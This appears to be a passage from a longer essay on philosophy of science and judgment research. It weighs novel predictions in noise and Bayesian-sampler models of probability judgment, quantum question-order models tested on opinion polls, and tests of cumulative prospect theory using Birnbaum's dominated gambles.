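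They also object that the model does not fit recent experiments on the conjunction fallacy. In the violinist experiment, most people who made the error paired mountaineering with the music lessons, although they thought the umbrella more probable than the lessons. If mountaineering has nothing to do with either detail, the conjunction with the umbrella is the more probable one, and a noisy count should rank it highest more often.

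Costello and Watts replied that their model can reproduce these results for certain values of *d* and Δ*d*. Two years later, Costello and colleagues rightly called this reply "to some extent unconvincing" because it lacked a theoretical reason for those values. Choosing a noise rate to reproduce the violinist result is accommodation, and the same rate would have to work for the weather and for Linda. Costello and colleagues also admitted that nobody had direct evidence of the misreading. They had inferred its rate from the errors it was meant to explain.

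### A cautious correction for small samples

In 2020, Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater proposed a different source for the same bias. In their model, the Bayesian sampler, people read their memories correctly but look at only a few cases, and they adjust their estimates for the small sample. For example, if someone with no prior idea of the proportion of red balls in an urn draws one ball and it is red, the estimate with the smallest average squared error is two thirds rather than 100%.

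Let *N* be the number of remembered cases and *S* the number in which the event occurred. The corrected estimate is

(*S* + *b*) / (*N* + 2*b*)

where *b* describes what the person expected before looking. A value of 1 means that she thought all proportions equally likely. The correction works as if she had seen *b* extra cases of each kind. On average *S* is *N* × P, and the formula becomes (1 − 2*d*)P + *d*, with *d* = *b*/(*N* + 2*b*). With eight remembered cases and *b* = 1, *d* is exactly 0.1. The average estimates are then 0.34, 0.58, 0.26 and 0.66, the same as those in the table.

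Every result above about average answers to such questions, including the sum that should be zero and the leftover *d*, therefore supports the Bayesian sampler as much as the noise model. If people use smaller samples for conjunctions, *d* is larger for them, which has the same effect as Δ*d*. A successful new prediction had favoured both theories over some of their rivals but could not distinguish between the two.

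Sundh, Zhu and colleagues, in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, found that the noise model and the Bayesian sampler make different predictions about how much a person's answers vary when she answers the same question several times. For an event that never happens, with *N* = 8 and *d* = 0.1, both models predict an average answer of 0.1. In the noise model, she misreads each remembered case with a probability of 0.1, so her count is sometimes zero, sometimes one and occasionally more, and her answers vary. In the Bayesian sampler, she counts zero every time and the correction turns each zero into exactly 0.1, so her answers do not vary.

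For any event, if *M* is the average answer, the variance of the answers is

noise model: *M*(1 − *M*) / *N*

Bayesian sampler: *M*(1 − *M*) / *N* − *d*(1 − *d*) / *N*

Both models predict that the variance of repeated estimates, plotted against their average *M*, forms an arch that is highest in the middle. The variance falls to zero at averages of 0 and 1 in the noise model, and at *d* and 1 − *d* in the Bayesian sampler. If we fit a straight line relating the variance to *M*(1 − *M*), the noise model implies an intercept of zero and the Bayesian sampler a negative one. Most other sources of variation, such as typing errors, would make the intercept positive. A heuristic that gives a fixed answer with random error added would also make it positive, and would produce almost no arch.

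Sundh and colleagues used two experiments from 2020 and two new ones, in which people answered each question three times. Three experiments were about the weather in England and one about future events such as an early general election. The intercept was negative and statistically significant in all four, at −0.026, −0.007, −0.024 and −0.006. The estimated samples were small, at about three to seven cases per judgment. The researchers found no significant intercepts when they ran the analysis on simulated people who made no correction.

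This is close to an ideal test between two theories. The Bayesian sampler's makers did not use the relation between mean and variance to build it, the noise model implies a different intercept, and a positive intercept would have counted against both. However, the researchers did not preregister the analysis. The effect appeared across groups but was significant for few individuals (4 of 84 in one experiment), which they expected with only three answers per question. A model in which people represent probabilities on a logarithmic scale can also produce a negative intercept if its noise is large enough.

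The four experiments also gave an unexpected value for *b*, between 0.24 and 0.35. Values below 1 mean that people expect most events to be either very likely or very unlikely. Zhu and his co-authors had already compared their model with a 2006 study of how often people use expressions of probability in everyday language and what probabilities they take those expressions to mean. The distribution from that study corresponds to a *b* of 0.27, which gives the prior some independent support.

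The test cannot show whether people also misread their memories, because misreading changes the average and the variance together, which moves a person's answers along the same arch and leaves the intercept unchanged. Sundh and colleagues accept that a model with both processes is possible. They think misreading may contribute little, because the correction alone accounts for a *d* of 0.04 to 0.08 and earlier work on the noise model estimated the total at about 0.1. They also find it odd that the same misreading would affect events that people only imagine, such as next year's election. Costello and colleagues assume that it does, because people seem to use similar mental processes to remember the past and to imagine the future.

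## Question order and a prediction with no adjustable numbers

The quantum account did badly on the Irish weather questions, but the same mathematics had already led to a precise prediction about opinion polls. In September 1997 the polling company Gallup asked about 1,000 Americans whether President Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and whether Vice President Al Gore was. Half were asked about Clinton first and half about Gore first. Among those asked about Clinton first, 50% trusted him, compared with 57% of those asked about him second. For Gore, the figures were 68% and 60%. The gap between the two men was therefore 18 points in answers to the first question and 3 points in answers to the second.

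Pollsters call this a question-order effect. It counts as a bias because swapping two questions gives nobody any new information about either man. The effect takes several forms. In a 1995 poll about the Republicans Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, the gap grew when each man came second. In a 1996 poll about racial hostility, people were more likely to say that many white people dislike black people if they had just been asked whether many black people dislike white people, and vice versa. Each pattern is easy to explain afterwards, for instance by saying that people see Clinton and Gore as alike, but such explanations do not predict what the next poll will show.

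### Answering as a change of state

Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, proposed that answering a question changes the state of mind from which a person answers the next one. They borrowed the mathematics of quantum theory, but Busemeyer and Wang (2015) say their research is not concerned with whether the brain is a quantum computer.

As in the quantum account of the Linda problem, an arrow represents a person's beliefs, and the squared length of its shadow along an answer's direction gives the probability of that answer. The directions for "yes" and "no" to the same question are at right angles. Once a person has answered, her arrow points in the direction of the answer she gave.

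In the simplest version, all the directions lie on a flat page. Suppose the "yes" directions for Clinton and Gore are 28 degrees apart, so the two "no" directions are too. Someone who has just said "yes" to Clinton says "yes" to Gore with a probability of cos² 28°, or 0.78. Someone who has just said "no" to Clinton says "no" to Gore with the same probability. So 78% of people give the same answer to both questions, whatever they thought at the start. The angle is the same if they hear about Gore first, so the share is still 78%.

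The model still allows order effects, because the starting arrow determines how many people say "yes" to whichever question comes first. In an example from Wang and Busemeyer, the directions are 45 degrees apart. When each name comes first, 70% trust Clinton and 96% trust Gore. Each figure falls to 50% when that name comes second.

The prediction is known as the quantum question equality, or QQ equality. For any two yes-or-no questions A and B,

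P(yes to A, then yes to B) + P(no to A, then no to B) = P(yes to B, then yes to A) + P(no to B, then no to A)

Wang and Busemeyer write the equality in terms of the people who give different answers, which is equivalent. Yearsley, in *The Quantum Question Equality*, prefers the version above because it makes the symmetry easier to see.

The equality also holds when there are many dimensions and an answer corresponds to a whole plane or something larger. Let *P* be the operation of projecting the arrow onto "yes" to A, and *Q* the same for B. Then 1 − *P* and 1 − *Q* project it onto "no". With A asked first, the share of matching answers depends only on the starting arrow and the combination

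*PQP* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *Q*)(1 − *P*) = 1 − *P* − *Q* + *PQ* + *QP*

The two sides are equal because projecting a second time onto the same answer changes nothing (*PP* = *P*). Swapping *P* and *Q* leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the share is the same with B asked first. Order effects arise because *PQ* and *QP* can be different operations, but they don't change this total because it contains both.

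To reproduce a particular poll, a researcher would have to fit the starting arrow, the directions and perhaps the number of dimensions. None of these affects the equality, so it can be tested without fitting any parameters. Similarly, the noise rate cancels out of the sum that the noise model predicts will be zero.

### The Clinton and Gore poll

The table covers only the people who said "yes" or "no" to both questions, so its percentages differ slightly from Gallup's.

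| | Clinton asked first (447 people) | Gore asked first (432 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust both | 49.0% | 56.3% |
| Trust neither | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| **Same answer to both** | **77.9%** | **77.6%** |
| Trust only Clinton | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| Trust only Gore | 17.7% | 19.9% |

Asking about Gore first raised the share who trusted both men by about seven points and lowered the share who trusted neither by about eight, so the total share giving matching answers hardly changed. The totals for the two question orders were also within one third of a point of each other in the Gingrich and Dole poll, and within two points in the racial hostility poll.

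Wang and Busemeyer argue that the usual rival models give no reason to expect this equality. In classical probability, "yes to both" is the same event in either order, so a Bayesian model has no order effects unless the modeler adds question order as an extra fact. The model can then fit any pattern. Markov models, in which each state leads to the next with some probability, can include a memory of earlier answers. But the chance of moving from one answer to another need not equal the chance of moving back, so these models do not generally imply the equality either.

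The equality was therefore a new prediction in 2013. The polls already existed, but nobody had noticed the regularity in them, Wang and Busemeyer had not used it to build the model, and the familiar alternatives did not imply it.

### Seventy surveys and one exception

In *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) tested the equality on 70 national surveys of 651 to 3,006 people each and on two laboratory experiments from the 2013 paper, and reported strong support. For each survey, Busemeyer and Wang plot how much the order changed the share answering "yes" to A and "no" to B against how much it changed the share answering "no" to A and "yes" to B. If the equality holds, the two changes add up to zero and every point falls on a line through zero with a slope of −1. The points lay close to that line, with a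 correlation of −0.82.

Many of the 70 surveys repeated the same questions, so they provide fewer than 70 independent tests. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci, 2016) lists the questions. Twenty-six surveys asked whether people approved of the president and whether they were satisfied with the country, and another 15 asked about Republican and Democratic leaders in Congress, so 41 surveys used just two pairs of questions. Also, only 17 of the 72 data sets had an overall order effect above 0.1 on the measure that Wang and colleagues used. In the other 55, the two shares of matching answers could not have differed by more than ten points under any theory.

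Small violations would also have been hard to detect in a single survey. The median data set had 741 people, or about 370 for each order. If 22% of people answer the two questions differently, as in the Clinton and Gore poll, the gap between the two orders has to reach about six points to be statistically significant. In the laboratory experiments, with 224 people each, it had to reach ten to twelve points.

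The equality failed, however, in a 1999 Gallup poll that asked whether two disgraced baseball players, Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson, should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. When the Rose question came first, 66% gave the same answer for both men, compared with 81% when the Jackson question came first. Wang and Busemeyer reported this result in 2013, but the 72 data sets of 2014 do not include it.

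Their explanation is that the equality depends on the auxiliary assumption that nothing changes a person's state between the two questions except answering the first. Gallup broke this assumption by telling people about each player's gambling scandal just before asking about him. This explanation is not ad hoc by Popper's standard, because it has further testable consequences. For example, the equality need not hold if a pollster puts a third question between the other two. The magazine Inside Science reports that the researchers checked such a survey and found that the equality did not hold, as they had predicted.

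*Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) raises the good objection that we could treat the background information as part of each question. Gallup would then have asked two longer questions back to back, and the equality should have held. The model does not specify where a question begins, so its defenders have some freedom to decide which polls count as tests. They also overstate their case by writing that the model predicted the equality would fail, since violating the assumption only removes the reason to expect equality.

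A small independent test gave mixed results. In *Perceptions of document relevance*, people judged documents found by a search, and the order of the judgments affected the answers for four of the five search topics. The equality held for two of those four. The researchers could not tell whether small samples or a fault in the model caused the other two failures.

### Getting the equality without quantum rules

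People sometimes repeat themselves, and this alone can produce the equality. Suppose that a fraction *r* of people give the second question whatever answer they gave the first, while everyone else answers it as if it had come first. Let *a* and *b* be the shares who say "yes" to A and to B when each comes first. Only people who do not repeat can give different answers, so the share of different answers is

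(1 − *r*) × [*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*b*]

Swapping *a* and *b* changes nothing, so the share is the same in either order. In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) gives a similar short proof and concludes that satisfying the equality is not enough to show that a process is quantum.

This simple model gets other things wrong. For Clinton and Gore, an *r* of 0.54 gives the right share of different answers. But with that value, the model implies that trust in Clinton should rise by 12 points when he is asked about second and trust in Gore should fall by 12, while the changes in the table are about 5 and 9. The model also always pulls the two ratings together, so it cannot explain why the gap between Gingrich and Dole grew or why both ratings of racial hostility rose. Wang and colleagues had considered a model like this. According to Kang,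 they rejected it because it predicts order effects in proportion to the difference between *a* and *b*, and the observed correlation between the two was only 0.04.

They also challenged others to find a classical explanation. Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder responded in *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* with a wider class of repeat-choice models. In some of these the equality follows with no parameter to fit, and in others it is very likely before anyone looks at the data. They report that the models account for the surveys about as well as the quantum model does. They also argue that Wang and colleagues treated all respondents to a survey as alike, which can lead to rejecting a correct classical model.

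Costello and Watts derived the equality from their noise model in *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning* (2018). Question order has no effect in the original model, so they added priming, which makes memories that a person has just counted for one question more likely to come up again for the next. In their derivation, a "yes" to the first question raises the chance of a "yes" to the second by some amount *k*, and a "no" raises the chance of a "no" by the same amount. The share of matching answers is then *k* higher than if the answers were unrelated, whichever question comes first.

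Priming also led Costello and Watts to predict that the order effect would be larger the more closely the answers to the two questions are linked, and positive if a "yes" to one goes with a "yes" to the other. The quantum model cannot predict this, because its measure of similarity between two questions has to be estimated from the order effect itself. The predicted and observed effects correlated at 0.41 across the 72 data sets, and at 0.71 across the 17 with the largest order effects.

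The formula predicts that answers to both questions shift in the same direction by the same amount, because the link between A and B is the same as the link between B and A. This fits the racial hostility poll, but trust in Clinton rose while trust in Gore fell. The formula also conflicts with the derivation of the equality, because it raises the chance of a "yes" to the second question by *k* whatever the first answer was. Under that rule, the shares of matching answers in the two question orders differ by 2*k*(*a* − *b*), so the equality fails unless *a* and *b* are equal. The correlations therefore support a link between association and order effects, but not the version of priming that yields the equality.

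### More equations for the quantum model

Boyer-Kassem and colleagues looked for other consequences of the quantum model that could be checked against existing data. In the simplest version, which represents each answer as a single direction, the 28-degree angle determines both the total share of matching answers and the chance that the second answer matches a given first answer. That chance must be the same after a "yes" as after a "no", and the same whichever question comes first. The researchers call these constraints the Grand Reciprocity equations.

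The table shows that in the Clinton and Gore poll, 92% of those who trusted Clinton went on to trust Gore, but only 62% of those who distrusted Clinton went on to distrust Gore. With Gore first, the corresponding figures were 74% and 89%. The picture of arrows on a page requires all four percentages to be equal, so it does not describe this poll, even though the total of matching answers is as predicted.

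Boyer-Kassem and colleagues compared the four probabilities in pairs for all 72 data sets, with a cautious correction for the six comparisons in each. In 65 data sets, at least one pair differed significantly. The other seven showed no order effect for a quantum model to explain. This result rules out the simplest quantum model in every data set that has an order effect.

Versions of the model with more dimensions, which represent an answer as a plane or a larger space, do not have to satisfy the new equations. Wang and Busemeyer presented the flat picture only as an illustration, so the result does not contradict their general model. But the general model's fit is less impressive if hardly anything besides the equality constrains it. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues call for general tests of these larger models and say that anyone proposing one should specify all its parameters. A related paper,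 *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* (2016), uses the QQ equality as one of three tests of the quantum explanation of errors like the one about Linda.

Another test is to ask question A, then B, then A again. If answering B changes a person's state, some people should give a different answer to A the second time. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, tried this with 325 people and 12 sets of issues and reported that the results supported the model. Yet people often repeat the answer they just gave. *Quantum-like cognition and decision making in the light of quantum measurement theory* (2025) argues that the type of quantum model that yields the equality is too narrow to cover all such effects together. Wider quantum models can cover more, but Kang points out that some of them violate the equality.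 A theorist who widens the model to explain repeated answers may therefore lose the prediction that made it attractive.

### Credit after rivals catch up

The success of the equality still counts against every model that gives no reason to expect it. These include Markov models with unrestricted steps and the traditional explanation that people anchor on their first answer and adjust from there, which yields the equality only if the biases in the two orders happen to be equal. But the equality cannot favour the quantum model over a repeat-choice model that also implies it. In Musgrave's sense, the prediction was new relative to its rivals in 2014 but no longer is. A prediction can lose credit because of later work, since evidence supports one theory over another only if it is more probable under one than the other, and a rival that nobody had written down in 2014 could already have been true.

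The makers of the later models knew about the equality and built the models to accommodate it. By Howson's reasoning, this counts against the models only to the extent that they are flexible. If just one in five equally probable versions of a repeat-choice model implied the equality, the result would favour the quantum model by five to one. Kellen and colleagues say that nearly all versions of their models come close to the equality, in which case the penalty almost disappears. Repeating an answer is also such a common habit that a model based on it may deserve a higher prior probability than one based on quantum rules for judgment.

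The quantum model's advantage is that the equality followed from the standard rules for projecting an arrow, and its makers did not choose a version to get it. *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition*, a recent review, still describes the equality as a signature of quantum-like structure, because there is no free parameter that could hide a failure. It is true that there is no such parameter, but a signature should belong to only one theory. Yearsley also finds it far from clear which feature of quantum theory produces the equality, and therefore hard to know what we can learn from it about thinking. He thinks it very unlikely to extend to more than two questions, or to questions with more than two answers.

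Ordinary polls can still distinguish one version of the repetition model from the quantum model. If people repeat a "yes" 60% of the time but a "no" only 40% of the time, then by Kang's formula the share of matching answers differs between the two question orders by 0.2 times the difference between *a* and *b*. For Clinton and Gore that is about 4.5 points, too little for a typical survey to detect. If 10% of people agree with one question and 90% with the other, it is 16 points, about as large as the gap in the Rose and Jackson poll.

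## Prospect theory and choices it was not built to fit

Prospect theory, the best-known account of how people choose between gambles, has several adjustable parameters, unlike the quantum question equality, which has none. But the current version of prospect theory rules out certain choices whatever values those parameters take, so researchers can test it on those choices without fitting them first.

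Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 as a rival to expected utility theory, which economists used both as a standard of rational choice and as a description of what people do. In expected utility theory, a person assigns a utility to each possible outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the results and picks the gamble with the highest total. Prospect theory keeps the multiplying and adding but changes the numbers used.

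### Values and weights

In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which is usually what they have now. The value of a gain or loss grows more slowly as the amount gets larger, so the step from $10 to $20 matters more than the step from $110 to $120. Losses also count for more than gains of the same size. Psychologists call this loss aversion, and they still dispute where it comes from. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, fitted these formulas to the choices of 25 graduate students:

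*v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for a gain of *x*

*v*(−*x*) = −2.25 × *x*^0.88 for a loss of *x*

People then multiply each value by a decision weight instead of the probability itself. For a gamble with one prize, the weight is

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / [*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ]^(1/γ)

where γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 1% chance of a gain gets a weight of 0.055, a 50% chance gets 0.42 and a 99% chance gets 0.91. People therefore treat unlikely prizes as likelier than they are, and likely prizes as less likely.

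Suppose a person can take a coin toss that wins $150 or loses $100, for an average gain of $25. In prospect theory, the win adds 0.42 × 82.2 = 34.6 and the loss subtracts 0.454 × 2.25 × 57.5 = 58.8, where 2.25 is the extra weight on losses. The total is −24.2, so the theory predicts that she will refuse. Without the factor of 2.25, the total would be +8.5 and the theory would predict that she accepts.

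### The choices it was built to explain

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which people's usual preferences contradict expected utility theory. Kahneman and Tversky used a version with smaller prizes. Most people prefer a sure 2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Removing a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options leaves a 34% chance of 2,400 or a 33% chance of 2,500, and most people then prefer the 33% chance of 2,500. This switch violates the theory's independence axiom, under which something that two options share cannot affect the choice between them.

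The weights explain the switch because going from 99% to 100% raises the weight by 0.088, while going from 33% to 34% raises it by only 0.005. The extra 1% is therefore worth more than the extra 100 in the original choice but not in the reduced one.

The theory also explains why the same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance. People overweight a small chance of a large gain, which makes them seek risk, and a small chance of a large loss, which makes them avoid it. When the gain or loss is likely, the pattern reverses. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four parts of this pattern, which earlier experiments had already found. Tversky and Kahneman begin the 1992 paper with five known findings, including the Allais choices and loss aversion, and call them the minimum an adequate theory must explain. All this is accommodation of known results, although one simple set of curves covers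 many of them.

### What changed in 1992

The 1979 theory applied *w* to each outcome's probability separately, which can overvalue gambles with many outcomes. Suppose a gamble pays $90, $91 and so on up to $99, each with a 10% chance. Each prize gets a weight of 0.186, so the ten weights add up to 1.86 and, under the formula, the gamble is worth about $190. A person who followed the formula would turn down a sure $100 for a gamble that pays at most $99.

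That choice violates stochastic dominance. One gamble dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more, and a better chance for some amount. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky dealt with the problem by assuming that people notice obviously dominated options and discard them before weighing the rest. Critics objected to this extra step, and the 1992 version, called cumulative prospect theory, made it unnecessary. It ranks the prizes and applies *w* to the chance of winning at least a given amount:

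weight of a prize = *w*(chance of that prize or better) − *w*(chance of something better)

If all the outcomes are gains, these weights always add up to 1, and a dominated gamble can never come out ahead.

Tversky and Kahneman admitted that this change had a drawback, because the new version could not explain why people choose dominated gambles when the dominance is hard to see. In 1986 they had found that 58% of 124 people chose a dominated gamble when its description hid the dominance. The change was not ad hoc by Popper's standard, but they already had a result that went against one of its consequences.

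### A worse gamble that most people choose

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum found a way to construct such gambles systematically. Imagine two lotteries with 100 tickets each:

| Tickets | Better gamble | Worse gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1–85 | $96 | $96 |
| 86–90 | $96 | $90 |
| 91–95 | $14 | $12 |
| 96–100 | $12 | $12 |

The better gamble pays more than the worse one on ten tickets and the same on the rest. Participants saw the two gambles without this table. One offered a 90% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $14 and a 5% chance of $12. The other offered an 85% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $90 and a 10% chance of $12.

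Cumulative prospect theory implies that people will prefer the better gamble, whatever the shape of the theory's curves. Both gambles can be made from a simpler one with 100 equally likely tickets, 90 paying $96 and 10 paying $12. Raising five of the $12 tickets to $14 gives the better gamble, and lowering five of the $96 tickets to $90 gives the worse one. Each change splits one prize into two parts, but in the theory splitting alone doesn't change a gamble's value. If the 90 tickets paying $96 are split into groups of 85 and five, the groups get weights of *w*(0.85) and *w*(0.90) − *w*(0.85), which add up to *w*(0.90) for any weighting function *w*. With the 1992 parameter estimates, the better gamble is worth $70.27 and the worse one $69.73.

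In Birnbaum's configural-weight models, a gamble's value is an average of its prizes, and a prize's weight depends on both its probability and its rank. In the version he published with McIntosh in 1996, the lowest of three prizes gets 0.51 × *p*^0.6, the middle one 0.33 × *p*^0.6 and the highest 0.16 × *p*^0.6. Dividing by the total turns these numbers into shares:

| | Lowest prize | Middle prize | Highest prize | Value |
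|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better gamble | $12 (29%) | $14 (19%) | $96 (52%) | $56 |
| Worse gamble | $12 (39%) | $90 (17%) | $96 (44%) | $62 |

The model gives 48% of the weight to the better gamble's two low prizes combined and 39% to the worse gamble's single low prize, although ten tickets pay a low prize in each gamble. It therefore implies that most people will choose the worse gamble.

Birnbaum had not based these numbers on choices of this kind. The rank factors came from an earlier experiment on a different question, and he chose the exponent of 0.6 to match the cash values that Tversky and Kahneman had published in 1992. He described the recipe in 1997, before the test results were published. Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998), in *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*, then gave 100 undergraduates a booklet of 134 choices, four of which followed the recipe. In the pair above, 73% of the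 students chose the worse gamble, and in the other three pairs 61%, 73% and 73% did. Forty-one students chose the worse gamble all four times, and nine never chose it. If all the students had been guessing, about six would be expected in each of these groups.

If a theory predicts that people prefer the better gamble, random error cannot explain why 70% chose the worse one, because careless or bored people would do so at most half the time. The students also stated how much they would pay to get their preferred gamble instead of the other. On average they offered $7.98 more for the worse gamble, and the model had predicted $5.02.

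Later experiments gave similar rates. Birnbaum and Navarrete reported 67% in another group of 38 students, 76% among 31 students who could win real money, and 74% among 110 people who saw five new pairs. In *A Comparison of Five Models that Predict Violations of First-Order Stochastic Dominance* (2005), Birnbaum collected seven studies with 1,802 participants, in which a majority chose dominated gambles. Birnbaum ran or helped to run all of these experiments.

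### Splitting a prize and raising a shared one

If the way a gamble divides its prizes causes the error, dividing them differently should remove it. In the experiment with 31 students, Birnbaum also described both gambles in four parts, as in the table of tickets. The better gamble offered an 85% chance of $96 and 5% chances of $96, $14 and $12, and the worse one offered an 85% chance of $96 and 5% chances of $90, $12 and $12. With this description, 29 of the 31 chose the better gamble. Twenty-one students switched from the worse gamble to the better one when the description changed, and nobody switched the other way. Cumulative prospect theory treats the two descriptions as the same choice.

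Another of the paradoxes starts with a choice between two gambles. The cautious one has an 80% chance of $2, a 10% chance of $40 and a 10% chance of $44. The bold one has an 80% chance of $2, a 10% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $98. A second choice raises the shared $2 to $10 in both gambles, and raises the $40 to $44 in the cautious one. The cautious gamble then has an 80% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $44, and the bold one has a 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $98.

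In the cumulative theory, raising the shared prize cannot change the preference, because it remains the lowest prize in both gambles. Raising the $40 improves only the cautious gamble, so anyone who preferred that gamble at the start should still prefer it. The 1996 model implies that people will switch to the bold one. In Birnbaum and Navarrete's experiment, 31 students did, while 12 switched the other way. Across 27 such comparisons, people made 662 switches that the cumulative theory excludes and 426 that it allows. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on dominance, since in most cases people did not switch.

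Birnbaum (2006) lists four properties that every version of cumulative prospect theory implies and that people systematically violate. They are dominance, the neutrality of splitting, the rule about raising a shared low prize, and a similar rule about lowering a shared high prize.

### How new was the prediction?

As a test of cumulative prospect theory, the prediction was new in use and new against rivals, but it was less new relative to the original 1979 prospect theory. If we weight each prize separately, using the 1992 curves, the worse gamble gets a value of 44.9 and the better one 42.0. The 1979 formula covered only simpler gambles, but its weighting method also implies that people will choose the worse gamble unless they notice that the other dominates it. Tversky and Kahneman removed this implication from cumulative prospect theory, although it turned out to be true.

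The theory would still fail if it went back to separate weights. If each prize has its own weight, independent of the others, a branch that two gambles share cannot affect the choice between them. Birnbaum and Navarrete changed the value of such a branch and found that preferences shifted, more often in the direction the 1996 model had predicted. The cumulative theory can produce this shift, but only with a γ above 1, which reverses the usual curve. When Birnbaum and Navarrete fitted γ separately, the median was 0.83 for gambles with two prizes and 1.18 for those with three.

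Birnbaum and Chavez soon found choices that contradict Birnbaum's 1996 model too, and he turned to a related model called TAX, which he had first proposed with Stegner in 1979. In its simplest form, a quarter of each prize's weight in a three-prize gamble transfers to every worse prize. Under TAX, the worse gamble is worth $63 and the better one $46, so TAX predicts the same error. The prediction that counted against cumulative prospect theory had therefore come from a model that was itself wrong, as Whewell's critics would have expected.

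TAX also fit students' choices better than the cumulative theory did. With parameters taken from earlier work, TAX fit better for 63 students and the cumulative theory for 37. When both theories had five parameters fitted to each student, TAX fit better for 81. Giving the cumulative theory ten parameters did not help with the dominance problems, where it implied error rates of 22% to 33% and the actual rates were 61% to 73%.

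### Did people misread the gambles?

These students seem to have understood what they were choosing, though a defender of prospect theory could question this. The booklet also contained 12 choices with obvious dominance, in which one gamble had a higher prize or a better chance and everything else was the same, and the students chose the worse gamble in only 4% of these. Birnbaum and Navarrete had excluded the few students who chose the worse gamble more than twice, but the further group of 38, with no such exclusions, made the recipe's error about as often.

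Perhaps the error arises when people compare the two gambles, because they cancel the parts that look alike and judge by what is left. Birnbaum and Yeary tested this idea by asking people to price each gamble on its own, as buyers and as sellers. The worse gamble still got the higher average price in all four pairs, from both points of view.

The students who chose correctly once the prizes were split evidently accepted the principle of dominance, and in that sense they had misread the gambles. But a theory of how people choose has to cover choices they would regret on reflection, and prospect theory covers many of them. It includes a framing stage, in which people form a picture of the options before valuing them. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that there was no formal theory of this stage. A defender can therefore say that people framed the worse gamble as "two good prizes and one bad one",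 and that the cumulative formula applies only after that. Unless the defender can say in advance when people will frame a gamble this way, no result could count against the formula.

Other theories have been defended in the same way. Eduard Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig proposed the priority heuristic, in which people compare two gambles one feature at a time, beginning with the smallest prize, and stop at the first large difference. The heuristic predicts that people will choose the better gamble in Birnbaum's pair. Birnbaum (2008) reports that about 70% of undergraduates chose the other one, and that the three psychologists replied that people may use a different heuristic from their "adaptive toolbox" for such pairs. Gigerenzer had complained that one or another of Kahneman and Tversky's heuristics would always fit the result, and the reply about the priority heuristic has the same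 weakness.

A more specific idea is that people dislike complicated gambles. In *Direct Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Charles Sprenger rejected the claim that a prize's weight depends on its rank. They also found that people did not violate dominance in the way that separate weights imply. They explained both results by aversion to complexity, which other researchers have pursued with riskless versions of gambles. If complexity means the number of prizes, it cannot explain Birnbaum's pair, because both gambles have three.

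### The 1979 choices in 19 countries

Birnbaum designed his gambles to expose a weakness in prospect theory, and few real decisions look like them. A theory that fails on them could still be the best short summary of how people choose in general.

The findings that prospect theory was built to explain replicate well. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), Kai Ruggeri, Sonia Alí and colleagues gave the choices from the original 1979 study to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing only the currencies and amounts. They found that 94% of the items replicated, though some effects were smaller than in 1979. The original study arranged its choices into 13 contrasts, of which 12 replicated. Ruggeri and colleagues group these contrasts into six departures from expected utility theory, including the preference for certainty and the overweighting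 of small probabilities.

This shows that the original findings were not flukes. It gives little further support to prospect theory's explanation of them, just as repeating a coin-toss experiment does not support one account of the gambler's fallacy over another. TAX, for example, also predicts the Allais choices, with the same parameters that predict the choice of the dominated gamble.

### How much could the theory have fitted?

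To find out how much a good fit to ordinary gambles is worth, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, fitted theories to invented data. They took 25 two-prize gambles from an experiment in which people had stated the sure amount they considered equal to each gamble. A computer then made up random amounts for the same gambles, keeping only sets of answers that respected dominance. The researchers fitted the theory to 1,000 such sets and compared its errors with those of a simple baseline that values every gamble at its average payoff:

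restrictiveness = average error of the fitted theory / average error of the baseline

A theory that can fit anything scores 0, and one that fits invented data no better than the baseline scores 1. The measure uses the size of the errors because counting exact fits can mislead. In one example, two models can each fit half of all possible data sets exactly. The data sets that the first model cannot fit form one large region, and it scores 0.30. Those that the second cannot fit are in scattered patches, so it always comes close to the data and scores only 0.02.

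They set this against a theory's completeness, which is its success on the real data:

completeness = (baseline's error − theory's error) / (baseline's error − smallest achievable error)

Cumulative prospect theory with three parameters was 95% complete, so it captured nearly everything that could be predicted about the average answers. But its restrictiveness was only 0.28, meaning that, given enough data, it would have predicted almost any behaviour well as long as people respected dominance. A rival theory with two parameters, in which people dislike outcomes that fall below what the gamble is worth to them, was more restrictive, at 0.47, but only 27% complete.

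Some of the theory's flexibility is useful. The parameter that bends the weighting curve, the counterpart of γ, greatly improved the fit to real people while adding little ability to fit invented ones. Another parameter, which raises or lowers the whole curve, did the opposite. Counting parameters would not have distinguished the two.

Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that dominance accounts for a large part of what the cumulative theory says about two-prize gambles. Choices between Birnbaum's three-prize gambles violate dominance. The theory also rules out more as gambles become more complicated, with a restrictiveness of 0.57 on a set of three-prize gambles and 0.83 on a set of six-prize gambles. A close fit to two-prize gambles is therefore weak evidence that the theory will fit gambles with more prizes.

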